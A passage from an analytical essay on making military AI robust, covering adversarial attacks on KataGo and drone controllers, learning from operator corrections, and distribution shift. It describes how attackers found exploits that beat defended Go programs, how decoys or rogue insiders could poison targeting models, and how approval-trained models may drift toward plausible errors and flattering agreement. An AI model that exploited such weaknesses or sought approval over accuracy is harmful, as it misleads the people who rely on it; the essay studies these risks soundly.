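The pursuer trained only against the latest version of the evader. Gavin and colleagues think a greater variety of opponents would help. One way to provide it is to keep a pool of past opponents. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, by Li, Liu and Gao (2026), describes such a pool for simulated battles between two pairs of fighters. The pool starts with one opponent that follows fixed rules. New versions of the agent join once they beat that opponent often enough, up to 50. Training mostly uses opponents of a chosen difficulty, which rises as the agent improves.

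The trained agent did well in 1,000 battles against each of several agents produced by other learning methods. A variant trained only against opponents of fixed difficulty also had a high win rate, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting to a single strategy. They may be right, but they show only the variant's win rate during training. To confirm overfitting, they would have to test the variant against unfamiliar opponents.

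The rule for managing the pool measures an opponent's difficulty by how often it beats the fixed-rule program. An opponent that used a trick to beat the learned agent but lost to all other players would get a low score and never enter the pool. Such opponents exist, at least in the game of Go.

An opponent can also create whole situations. In Hill (2025), *Co-Evolving Complexity*, an attacker sends enemy units down a grid towards four defenders, choosing each unit's lane, speed, health, weapons and armour. Stronger units use more energy. After 500 games in which both sides learned, the attacker threatened both flanks at once in 94 percent of games, and the defenders spread out to meet such threats in 93 percent. When only one side learned and the other acted at random, these rates were about 13 or 14 percent.

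Nobody programmed the flanking attack, which supports the claim that developers can generate situations without listing them. However, the attacker could only combine properties that Hill had provided, so it could not have invented a decoy. The counts are also weak evidence of skill, since defenders who face random threats rarely need to spread out. A better test would put both groups of defenders against an attacker that neither had met.

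### A dedicated attacker in the game of Go

A dedicated attacker trains to beat one system and does not have to be good at anything else. Wang and colleagues trained such an attacker against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, using as much computing as one V100, a data-centre processor, would do in over 15,000 days. It looks ahead before each move, and its search is measured in visits, the number of positions it examines.

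The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any board position but could not see the network's parameters. Against a version that did not look ahead, it first learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early. The team blocked that trick with a fixed rule and repeated the training. The new attacker lured KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. It was trained with less than 14 percent of KataGo's training compute and won over 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search. It still won 72 percent when KataGo used ten million visits per move, even though amateur players could beat the attacker.

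Idealised self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently stopped far short of that. Its opponents were always copies of itself, so they misjudged rings of stones in the same way, and training did not push them to build one deliberately.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, probably the most thorough experiment of this kind in any game.

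One defence was to train on known attacks. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 percent of its self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions typical of the ring attack. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further against the retrained program, the attacker's win rate rose from 0 to 92 percent. This further training used 8 percent as much compute as the defence. The new attack was a slight variation on the old one. A different attacker found an unrelated attack.

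The team's own, more ambitious defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against a frozen attacker and the rest against itself, to keep its general skill. It learned to beat each of these attackers in over 95 percent of games. The team then trained another attacker that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. This attacker won 81 percent of its games against the defended KataGo at 512 visits, although it was trained with less than 5 percent of the compute used to train that program.

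The last defence changed the architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer suspected that this made the network misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the program played at the level of top humans, but it still lost to the ring attack.

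| Defended program | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins, in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks in training, December 2023 | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91 |
| Known attacks in training, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65 |
| Known attacks in training, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4 |
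| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78 |

With the defences, old attacks mostly failed and new ones became harder to find. After the nine rounds, the fresh attacker's win rate fell from 81 to 4 percent when KataGo searched eight times as hard, and further training did not help the attacker, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended program at that level of search. But more search was not a complete defence, because the last attacker in the series still won 42 percent of its games at 65,536 visits.

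Finding a new attack took much less compute than building the program, but much more than patching it. The fresh attacker needed under 5 percent of the defended program's compute, a total that includes everything KataGo had used to learn Go. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. A force that knows about an attack can therefore probably fix the fault with a modest amount of compute, but it has to find the attack before the enemy uses it.

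Three of the nine improved versions seemed unusually robust because the attackers trained against them did badly. The last attacker in the series beat all three, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck on poor strategies. A military red team could likewise fail to break a system only because it lacked time or imagination.

These results count heavily against Premise 3, the claim that training on some surprises improves behaviour in similar ones. The successive ring attacks look much alike to a person, and a teacher can easily explain to a beginner how to defend against them. KataGo played many games decided by a ring, which reduced the damage from these attacks, but it learned to handle only particular versions of them.

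The experiment did not test some promising defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to train attackers with less compute, so that a program can practise against many more of them. They also mention methods that train a population of strategies, and DeepNash, which approximated an unexploitable strategy for the board game Stratego. Another possibility is to let the defended program keep learning while the attacker probes it, which it did not do in these experiments.

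### Drones under attack

Two recent studies of simulated drones report much better results against unfamiliar attacks. In *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a controller flies a small four-rotor drone while an enemy interferes with the drone's sensors, for example by sending false GPS signals. Canada's Department of National Defence helped fund the work.

ARMOR trains in two stages. In the first, a "teacher" network receives the sensor readings and the details of the attack, including which sensor is affected and by how much. It compresses these into a short summary, which the controller learns to use to fly the drone. In the second stage, a "student" network learns to produce the same summary from the last 200 sensor readings alone. Only the student and the controller go into the drone, since a real drone has no access to the details of an attack. The attacks in training come from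 a software tool that adds errors of preset kinds and sizes, not from a learned opponent.

Dash and colleagues compared ARMOR with a controller trained by RARL. In the main tests, training covered the attacked sensor. In a harder test, each controller trained on attacks against either the GPS or the gyroscope and then faced attacks on the other.

| Missions completed, in percent | GPS attack | Gyroscope attack |
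|---|---|---|
| RARL, main test | 82 | 78 |
| RARL, trained on the other sensor | 5 | 0 |
| ARMOR, main test | 87 | 83 |
| ARMOR, trained on the other sensor | 70 | 60 |

The two methods were only five points apart when training covered the attacked sensor. When the attacked sensor was unfamiliar, the RARL controller was nearly useless, while ARMOR kept most of its performance. The comparison also shows that robustness depends heavily on A, the set of allowed opponents, because an opponent that can interfere only with the GPS gives the controller no practice with a faulty gyroscope.

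Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026), in *ASGARD*, defend a drone against an enemy who has broken into its software and changes the controller's commands before they reach the motors. They trained a teacher and a student in the same way and added a monitor, a small network between the controller and the motors that tries to restore the original command. The drone completed 95 percent of missions when the enemy corrupted one of the four command channels (pitch, roll, thrust and gain, which scales overall speed) and 67 percent when the enemy corrupted all four.

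Salehi and Pattabiraman also trained ASGARD on attacks against a single channel and tested it on the other three. It completed an average of 77 percent of missions after training on pitch and 74 percent after training on gain. Results varied widely across the tested channels. After training on gain, ASGARD completed 96 percent of missions when the enemy altered thrust but only 44 percent when it altered pitch.

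The unfamiliar attacks in both studies had something in common with the attacks used in training. In the ARMOR study, the GPS attack makes the measured position drift by up to 20 metres, while the gyroscope attack makes the measured angle swing back and forth by up to 90 degrees. The sensor and the pattern of the error differ, but in both cases one sensor begins to disagree with the others and with the drone's recent movement. A controller that has learned to discount such readings could cope with either attack. This would also explain why ARMOR did worse when two unfamiliar errors occurred together, completing 50 to 55 percent of missions, since fewer reliable readings remained for comparison. ASGARD's unfamiliar attacks were closer to its training because they added the same sort of error to a different channel. Both studies used one type of drone and the same simulator for training and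 testing.

Salehi and Pattabiraman trained ARMOR on attacks against commands. With one channel corrupted, it completed about 50 percent of missions, compared with about 40 percent for a controller without any special defence. With all four channels corrupted, it completed none. Training could not fix this because ARMOR has no component that can correct a command after the controller has issued it.

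Neither drone study trained an attacker against the finished system, which is the most important difference from the Go experiments. ARMOR's 60 percent is an average over preset gyroscope errors. An enemy would look for the errors behind the other 40 percent and use those every time. An enemy who knew about ASGARD's monitor would try to change the commands after they passed through it. Salehi and Pattabiraman claim only that the monitor shortens the time available for tampering.

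A slightly different ring of stones did more damage than a switch from GPS to gyroscope errors, even though it looks like a much smaller change to a person. An optimisation procedure had selected it for the damage it caused. The drone studies are therefore good evidence that training can carry over to unfamiliar faults and to crude attacks that share a common structure, but they provide little evidence about a capable enemy who studies the system.

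### Is Go easier or harder to defend than war?

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be a favourable case. The rules are complete and never change, so the simulator is perfect. A program can easily practise on millions of games. Both sides see the whole board, and an attacker can only place a stone or pass. KataGo was far better than any human before the defences were added, whereas many military systems are worse than a trained analyst. The developers also knew exactly which weakness to remove.

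Training for robustness should also sacrifice less performance in Go than in image recognition. In Go, one side's gain is the other's loss, so resisting attacks is part of playing well. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) found that training image recognition models to withstand tiny deliberate distortions can reduce their accuracy on ordinary pictures. If adversarial training cannot make a program safe in Go, it seems unlikely to do so in a war with hidden forces, uncertain physics and an enemy whose possible actions nobody can list.

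However, the Go attackers had advantages that few enemies would have. They could query KataGo's network, which stayed the same, as often as they liked, and losing a game did them no harm. An air force that had to discover a weakness by flying against real air defences might get a few dozen attempts, and would lose aircraft in many of them. It might not learn why an attack had succeeded. KataGo also had no human supervisor, although any competent player watching the game could have seen the attacker surrounding its stones.

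Secrecy protects a military system only while the enemy has nothing similar to practise on. The enemy might capture a drone, steal the software or train a substitute on similar data. An attack developed on a substitute may work poorly at first. Without further training, the original ring attack won only 2.5 percent of games against the vision transformer. But Wang and colleagues report that human experts who understood the attack could use it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs consistently. An enemy might therefore need computing only to discover a tactic, which its soldiers could then carry out themselves.

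Systems built on commercial language models are more exposed because an enemy can experiment on the civilian version for the price of a subscription. The military version will have different instructions and data, and perhaps some additional training, so not every weakness will carry over. Military hardware is less exposed when few copies exist and the enemy has obtained none of them.

An enemy may also need only one success. A 4 percent win rate is poor in Go, but it could be useful to an enemy with hundreds of cheap drones and one very valuable target. At that rate, 100 independent attempts have a 98 percent chance of producing at least one success. The defenders might notice the pattern after the first few attempts and change their software, whereas the Go programs were frozen.

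The Go experiments are better evidence about testing than about how often enemies will succeed. They show that a system can defeat every attack its developers know and still have a closely related weakness that a new attacker can find. How easily a real enemy could find such a weakness depends on its access to the system, which armed forces can partly control.

Adversarial training faces an earlier obstacle in planning software, because the alternating procedure needs a score at the end of each round and planning doesn't supply one automatically, as Go and simulated air combat do. Developers could have two language models write opposing plans and use a computer wargame to pick the winner. The models would then learn whatever wins in that wargame, including ways to exploit its mistakes. If the game made supply convoys too hard to attack, for example, both models could come to rely on convoys,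 and further rounds of training would not reveal the error.

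## Learning from operators' corrections

Operators' corrections can provide a judgement where no score exists. Because they come from real work, they can include situations that no simulator contained, but they cover only the errors that somebody noticed.

### Four kinds of correction

In the simplest kind of correction, an operator relabels an object the system has detected, and developers add the image to the training set with its new label. One correction among millions of images has almost no effect unless the developers give it extra weight or collect many like it.

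A takeover of control yields a sequence of answers. When a pilot takes the controls from a tactical agent, the log holds the state s at each moment and the pilot's action a. Training then adjusts the policy to reduce the average of

(π(s) − a)²

so that the agent's own action in each of those states comes closer to the pilot's.

An officer can also state a preference between two plans for the same mission. Developers usually assume that each plan has a hidden merit r and that

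P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Officers choose each of two plans with equal merit half the time, and they choose a plan whose merit is 2 higher 88 percent of the time. Developers train a separate network, called a reward model, to give each plan the merit that best explains the recorded choices. They then train the planner by reinforcement learning to write plans with high merit. The reward model provides the missing score, but that score measures what officers choose, which may differ from what would work.

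A comment on a draft plan contains the most information and is the hardest to use. The software can add the comment to the model's prompt, the text that the model works from, and ask for a new draft. That changes the plan but not the model's parameters. To change the parameters, developers have to save the draft, the comment and the accepted revision, and fine-tune the model on them later. They also have to separate general lessons from instructions that suit one mission, such as a request to put a scout on the northern bridge.

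*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes an imagined future US Army headquarters that relies on such feedback. A fictional staff sergeant starts his career by checking how the software interprets images and sounds. Later he adjusts plans by highlighting a part and saying "good," "bad," or "fix that." This feedback takes little effort to collect, but "bad" doesn't specify whether he disliked the route, the timing or the risk to civilians.

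### Why copying an expert fails

An agent trained only to copy recordings of good pilots, without corrections, can make one mistake after another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain why in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The recordings contain only the states that the pilots reached. A mistake may take the agent into a state that the pilots never reached, where it hasn't learned what to do and is likely to make another mistake.

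Suppose a mission has T steps, a bad step costs at most 1, and the agent departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the states that the expert reaches. The agent has T chances to make its first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. The extra cost, compared with the expert, is therefore at most

T × ε × T = T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is 10. An agent that copies the expert correctly 99.9 percent of the time could thus lose the equivalent of 10 steps in 100, and doubling the length of the mission could quadruple the loss. This is an upper limit, but Ross and colleagues point out that in some problems the loss does grow with the square of T. The agent's own actions cause this distribution shift, so it can happen without any change in the enemy or the weather.

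Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Developers first train a policy on the expert's recordings. They then let the policy act, record the states that it reaches, and ask the expert for the right action in each of them. They add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat. The expert's advice now covers the places where the agent's own mistakes lead. Apart from a constant that doesn't grow with T, the limit on the extra cost becomes

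u × T × ε

where u is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over straight after it. If a mistake spoils only one step, u is 1 and the limit is 0.1 instead of 10. If recovery takes ten steps, the limit is 1. If recovery is impossible, u can be as large as T, and the limit goes back to 10.

The comparison between 10 and 0.1 slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because it uses the same ε for both methods. Under DAgger, ε is the error rate over all the states that the successive policies reached. These states are more varied than the expert's own, so the agent will probably make more errors in them.

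Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. With plain copying, more laps of data did not reduce the number of falls, because the expert's laps were similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the agent stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The copying agent often got stuck against an obstacle because no example showed how to get free, a gap DAgger filled by adding those moments to the training data.

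DAgger's guarantee is weakest for mistakes that nobody can undo, which are also the worst ones a combat agent can make. A drone that drifts off course can return to it, but an aircraft that flies too close to a missile launcher may not come back. In a simulator, no real aircraft are lost, and a pilot can label the moments before each simulated loss. The guarantee also assumes that the environment stays the same, but new enemy tactics could lead the agent into states that it never reached in training.

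### Taking the controls from a drone

In DAgger, the expert labels states without controlling the system. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) object in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* that an expert in this position cannot prevent a crash. In an earlier drone experiment with DAgger, the expert labelled each flight afterwards from slowed-down video. The labels also captured the expert's intention poorly, such as whether to make a slight correction or a sharp turn.

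The team, led from the US Army Research Laboratory, let people intervene instead. Four participants taught a simulated four-rotor drone to land on a small platform on top of a vehicle. A participant could take over at any time by holding a trigger on a game controller, and the program kept retraining the policy on the participant's actions. Each participant trained policies for 4, 8, 12 and 20 flights in three ways: demonstrations only, interventions only, and demonstrations for the first half of the flights followed by interventions for the second. The team then flew every policy 100 times and counted landings within half a metre of the platform's centre.

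After 20 training flights, the combined method landed successfully 90.25 percent of the time, compared with 76.25 percent for demonstrations alone. After 8 flights, the figures were 74.75 and 54 percent. The combined method also used 32 percent less human data on average. Interventions alone did worst. A policy that starts from random behaviour needs help almost everywhere, so participants spent their effort on basic flying. The combined method teaches basic flying through demonstrations first, then uses interventions to teach the recoveries that the demonstrations lack.

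With only four participants, the 14-point lead after 20 flights is a little over twice its standard error, so its exact size is uncertain. The tests support the claim that interventions repair gaps opened by the agent's own mistakes. Because they used the same simulator and task as the training, they provide no evidence about stronger wind or a different platform.

Interventions also provide less information than DAgger's labels. DAgger's guarantee depends on the agent's error over all the states it visits, but an operator who takes over labels only the states that seemed worrying. Suppose a pilot takes over two seconds after the agent has turned the wrong way. The log then contains the pilot's recovery but not what the agent should have done instead of turning. Goecks and colleagues trained only on what the participants did. Developers could gather far more data by also treating every moment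 without a takeover as correct flying, but the wrong turn would then go into the training set as a good example.

When an operator takes over, the machine isn't always wrong. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a pilot in a DARPA test of AI assistants for fighter cockpits switched off his assistant before it could help, convinced that it would endanger him. He may have been right, but if he wasn't, a developer who logged the event as a machine error would have trained it to avoid something harmless.

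### Comments on a plan

COA-GPT, the experimental planner mentioned earlier, also comes from the Army Research Laboratory. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 a mission, a description of the terrain, the position of every unit and a few lines of military doctrine. The model replied with a plan that assigned one order to each friendly unit. They then simulated the plan in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, where 16 friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The score rose by 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by 10 for each friendly unit that retreated across a bridge or was lost.

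Humans gave the model two comments as feedback. The first was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to send only the scout to a particular bridge and split the remaining ground units into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit. With these comments, the average score rose and the results varied less. The best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert who controlled the units throughout the game. Even without comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than the earlier reinforcement learning agents, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles.

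The plans also lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because COA-GPT gave its orders once, at the start, while the human expert and the other agents could adjust theirs during the battle.

Every plan received the same two comments, whatever its faults. This made the comparison consistent, but the comments were really tactical advice from people who knew the scenario rather than corrections. A version given the same advice in its first prompt might have scored just as well, and without testing that, nobody can tell how much the back-and-forth contributed. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because each version's 50 runs came from only five plans, each played ten times in a game where chance matters little. The enemy held fixed positions and flew a fixed patrol.

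The main limitation for reducing brittleness is that the model learned nothing lasting. The comments changed only the prompt, so the next mission would start from the same parameters. The experiment shows that an officer can steer a plan, which is useful, but it doesn't test whether corrections to one plan improve the next.

Gallitelli objects that the scoring resembles the body counts of the Vietnam War, because a plan that destroys the most enemy units may look best even if an encirclement would have achieved the aim with less bloodshed. He adds that the scores assume a perfectly observable battle with no friction. If developers kept only the comments that raised such a score, fine-tuning on them would build the score's faults into the model.

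### The errors that never reach the log

In a hypothetical example, developers rely on operators to notice a targeting system's errors. The system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Sixty errors look odd, such as a tank in a lake, and 40 look plausible, such as a fuel truck labelled as a launcher on a military road.

| | Errors | Caught by operators | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 60 | 48 | 12 |
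| Plausible | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| All | 100 | 52 | 48 |

Of 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, 60 are odd and 40 are plausible. Operators catch 80 percent of the odd errors but only 10 percent of the plausible ones, so odd errors make up 92 percent of the corrections. The 48 errors they miss, 36 of them plausible, are logged as approved outputs. The error rate calculated from the log is therefore 5.2 percent, about half the true rate.

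Such a log can still be useful. Suppose retraining removes exactly the errors that operators caught and does no harm elsewhere. The next 1,000 outputs then contain 48 errors, 12 odd and 36 plausible. If the operators' catch rates for each kind stay the same, they catch about 13 of these and miss 35, compared with 48 missed before retraining. But their overall catch rate falls from 52 percent to 28 percent, because the remaining errors are mostly the kind they miss.

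The outcome is worse if the developers treat approvals as correct answers, because the 48 approved errors then become wrong labels. Suppose these labels raise the number of plausible errors from 40 to 51, while the odd errors fall to 12 as before. The total falls from 100 to 63, but about 48 errors still get past the operators, as many as at the start. Corrections drop from 52 to about 15, so a commander who judged the system by its corrections would think it had improved greatly.

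Some errors never reach an operator. An officer named O'Callaghan told Air & Space Forces Magazine about a test in which algorithms narrowed down the data and analysts vetted what was left. He said that people identified more than 95 percent of what they were looking for when the AI showed them where to look. This is a sensible way to save time, but an analyst who looks only where the software directs can reject false alarms and never sees the targets it missed. Corrections from such work would nearly all change "target" to "not a target", and training on them would tend to make the recogniser miss more targets.

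### Automation bias and haste

The catch rates in the example are made up, but there are good reasons to expect people to overlook plausible errors. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes research published in January 2026 at the Wharton business school. The researchers found that users of language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the model's judgement even when they know it is wrong, which they call "cognitive surrender". The finding concerns users in general, and trained targeting analysts may be more careful.

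Better systems could make the problem worse. *From Reliability to Fit* takes up an argument by John Zerilli and his co-authors that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because regular failures keep people attentive. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, describes an opposite case in Military Times. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, often stopped with unexplained error messages, and operators got used to pressing P to proceed, dozens or even hundreds of times a day. Software faults caused six overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case, an operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly repeated the overdose.

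These two accounts are compatible if people stay alert only to failures they can recognise and act on. The Therac-25's messages gave operators no way to tell a serious fault from a trivial one. A targeting system that attached a vague warning to every third output would probably have the same effect, and its log would contain thousands of human approvals that meant very little.

Haste has a similar effect. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper as saying in March 2026 that AI tools can cut processes that take hours or even days to seconds. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* calls time "the most compelling performance metric" for AI in targeting. A former senior military official told Defense One that about two weeks into any conflict, a force has worked through its prepared targets and commanders start demanding new ones.

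Correcting an output also usually takes longer than approving it. If approval takes one click and relabelling takes two minutes, a busy analyst will leave small errors uncorrected. The log will then contain more corrections from quiet shifts than from the worst days of a campaign, when conditions are most likely to differ from the training data.

### Disagreements and missing answers

Careful operators can disagree about the same image. Suppose six out of ten analysts call a blurred object a launcher and four call it a truck. If the developers keep only the majority's label, training pushes the recogniser towards complete confidence about an image the analysts disagreed about. The developers could instead train it on the 60–40 split, so that its confidence reflects the disagreement.

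Preferences are harder to combine. If a bold commander and a cautious one compare the same two plans, they may choose opposite plans every time. A reward model trained on both commanders' choices would score the plans equally, helping neither. Developers could train a separate reward model for each commander, but one person's choices provide little training data, and the next commander would inherit a planner suited to someone else.

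In targeting, people may never learn whether an analyst's decision was right. If the analyst approves a target and a strike destroys the building, the rubble may not show what was inside. If the analyst rejects it, nobody strikes, and perhaps nobody looks at the building again. The log then records a decision but no outcome. The outcomes that investigators do establish are a skewed sample, because some places are easier to visit than others.

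Plans are even harder to judge. *From Reliability to Fit* points out that people may still dispute a plan's merit after the operation. A failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. Counting victories would take far too long to settle such disputes, because by the usual statistical standards it takes nearly 400 trials of each type of plan to distinguish one that works 60 percent of the time from one that works 50 percent of the time.

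### Corrupted feedback

Some feedback is false because somebody benefits from it. Gallitelli writes that US units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy casualties and played down their own to please their superiors. He cites a historical study in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. A force that trained a targeting model on its units' strike reports would give those units the same incentive to exaggerate, and the model would learn from the exaggerated reports.

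An enemy can corrupt the feedback without breaking into any computer. If it builds convincing decoys, analysts will confirm them as launchers, and each confirmation becomes a training label. This matters most for rare equipment. Five bad labels among a million images of trucks have almost no effect, but if the system has only 20 confirmed images of a new launcher and five show decoys, a quarter of the examples are wrong.

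Someone with access to the system can do more damage. Defense One reports that in March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, voiced concern about a "rogue developer who could poison the model". He was talking about a supplier's staff, but a stolen operator account with permission to relabel images would offer another way to poison it. Developers can record who made each correction, limit how much one account can change, and keep earlier versions of the model so they can restore them. However, the limit could also block valid corrections, because the first analyst to recognise a new enemy vehicle will also make an unusual number of similar changes from one account.

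### Models trained towards approval

Preference training can favour plausible errors over obvious ones, even if every operator is honest and the system has no intention to deceive. The reward model learns which outputs operators approve, and reinforcement learning then searches for outputs that score well. When operators compare outputs, they tend to reject odd errors but miss plausible ones. In the example with 100 errors, training would therefore push hardest against the 60 that operators could mostly see anyway. It might also favour confident wording and familiar manoeuvres, since a tired officer can approve them quickly.

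Chatbots for the general public already show a related problem. A Princeton paper from February 2026, quoted by Defense One, found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour affected users much as evidence confirming their existing beliefs would. It made them more confident but brought them "no closer to the truth". The study did not concern military planning, but a commander who hints at a favourite option before asking for an assessment is in much the same position as those users, and a model that agrees with him will receive few corrections.

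Testers could check for this by deliberately giving a planner bad comments. Goecks and Waytowich count it as a success that COA-GPT carried out both of their comments, which is reasonable when the comments are sensible. But an officer might also tell the planner to send the fuel convoy across a bridge that the enemy's guns cover. A good assistant would point out the danger before changing the plan, while one trained only on approval might make the change without a warning.

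### Does agreement with analysts measure correctness?

In *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter* (Wright, 2026), a transcript from February 2026, Colonel Jeff Pickler of the Army's 56th Multidomain Command Europe describes an AI system that his team is developing to find and process targets. The command expects to need 1,500 targets a day in a large war. People still check the system's work at several steps, and the team wants it to reach "between 90 to 95% concurrence" with a room full of analysts who work on the same set of targets.

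The comparison has one real merit. If the analysts work separately and don't see the system's answers, automation bias cannot inflate the agreement, as it can when an operator clicks "approve". But agreement is still not correctness. For yes-or-no decisions, if the analysts are right with probability h and the system agrees with them with probability g, the system's accuracy lies between

h + g − 1 and 1 − |h − g|

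If the analysts are right 90 percent of the time and the system agrees with them 90 percent of the time, its accuracy could be from 80 to 100 percent. If they are right only 80 percent of the time and the system agrees with them 95 percent of the time, its accuracy must be between 75 and 85 percent. A perfect system would agree with those analysts 80 percent of the time, so it would miss the 95 percent agreement target.

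The overall agreement rate also depends on the mix of cases. If only 5 of every 100 objects were valid targets, a system that rejected everything would agree with perfect analysts 95 percent of the time. The team would need separate agreement rates for the objects that analysts accept and those they reject. It would also need to know how often two groups of analysts agree. If they agreed 88 percent of the time, a system that agreed with one group 95 percent of the time would have learned some of that group's habits.

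At 1,500 targets a day, 90 to 95 percent agreement leaves 75 to 150 disagreements. People could examine these, and they would probably be the most useful corrections the team could collect. The other 1,350 or more targets would include errors that the analysts and the system share, and training on the analysts' labels would tend to add to those errors. Agreement is a reasonable first check for identifying vehicles but, as *From Reliability to Fit* argues, a much weaker one for predicting what an enemy intends. The agreement rate may matter a great deal, since Pickler said that his team intends to fully automate many of these processes by the next annual exercise.

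### How to find the missing errors

Developers can find errors that operators missed by auditing a random sample of approved outputs. In the example, operators approved 948 outputs, of which 48 were wrong. A sample of 80 would contain about four errors on average. Since each audited output stands for about 12 approved ones, four errors in the sample imply about 48 in total. The estimate is rough, because four errors in 80 are statistically compatible with a total of anywhere from about 13 to 117. A larger sample would narrow the range, but even a small one would show that some approved outputs are wrong.

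This works only if the auditor recognises the errors. An auditor who sees the same image next to the same machine label may well approve the label again. In independent relabelling, a second analyst therefore labels the image without seeing the earlier answers. Pickler's separate room of analysts is a version of this. This method removes the machine's influence, but the image is just as hard to label.

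Two independent reviewers can even give false reassurance. A common way to estimate a total number of errors is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the errors that each reviewer finds and m is the number that both find. Suppose both reviewers catch 80 percent of odd errors and 10 percent of plausible ones. Each finds 52, about 39 of them in common, and the formula gives about 70 errors when there are really 100. The formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. A reviewer with different information, such as radar data instead of a photograph, would make a better partner than a second pair of eyes on the same picture.

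Delayed review can correct an error that everyone made at the time. Weeks after a strike, analysts may have a clearer image, an intercepted message or a report from someone who visited the site, and no commander is waiting for their answer. Many strikes will still lack such evidence. Hindsight also distorts judgement, so reviewers should first judge the operator's decision on what was known at the time, and only then use the later evidence to correct the label.

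An armed force could also give people money, credit or working hours to search for errors. Rena DeHenre's proposed AI red team would do something similar. Searchers can concentrate on cases they find suspicious, which works better than random sampling for finding rare, plausible errors. But because they choose which cases to check, their findings can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. A flat payment per error would also encourage easy finds and false claims. The force could pay only after independent confirmation, and pay more for errors that operators had mistakenly approved.

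It is unclear how much of this armed forces do. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon even monitors how AI tools affect their users. A former senior official suggested that perhaps nobody had introduced such measures in the rush to deploy the models. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose sending operators' feedback from command centres to software engineers. This would help, but by itself it would provide only the 52 corrections, not the 48 missing errors.

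Developers could also measure the catch rates directly by adding outputs they know to be wrong to the operators' queue and withdrawing them before anyone acts on them. If operators caught 80 percent of the odd errors and 10 percent of the plausible ones, developers could divide the number of real errors caught of each kind by its rate. Forty-eight odd errors would become 60, and four plausible ones would become 40, which recovers the true total of 100. With only four plausible errors caught, the estimate would be uncertain. The planted errors would also have to be as convincing as the real ones, so developers would first need to find some of the plausible errors that their operators miss.

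## When real engagements differ from the training

Even a complete record of operators' corrections covers only past operations. Premise 4 is the claim that future engagements will stay close enough to the training for its benefits to hold. A short mathematical argument shows what "close enough" would have to mean.

### A limit on how much can go wrong

Suppose each decision has a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 means correct and 1 means completely wrong. P is again the training distribution and Q the distribution of situations in use. Each situation x includes both what the system observes and the right answer. The total variation distance between P and Q is

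TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no situation in common. The average loss, or error, then obeys

error in use ≤ error on the training distribution + TV(P, Q)

If the error on the training distribution P is 0.05 and the distance between P and the distribution in use, Q, is 0.4, the error in use can be at most 0.45. Turning P into Q means replacing 40 of every 100 cases. At worst, each replacement turns a correct decision into a wrong one, which adds 40 errors to the original five.

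The actual error may be much lower than the limit. In the earlier example, snow went from 1 percent of a recogniser's images to 80 percent, a distance of 0.79. The training error was about 0.03, so the limit is 0.82, but the error in the winter campaign was only 0.56. The error reaches the limit only if the system got every case that disappears right and gets every new case completely wrong. Weather seldom causes such a change, but an enemy who studies the system will try to.

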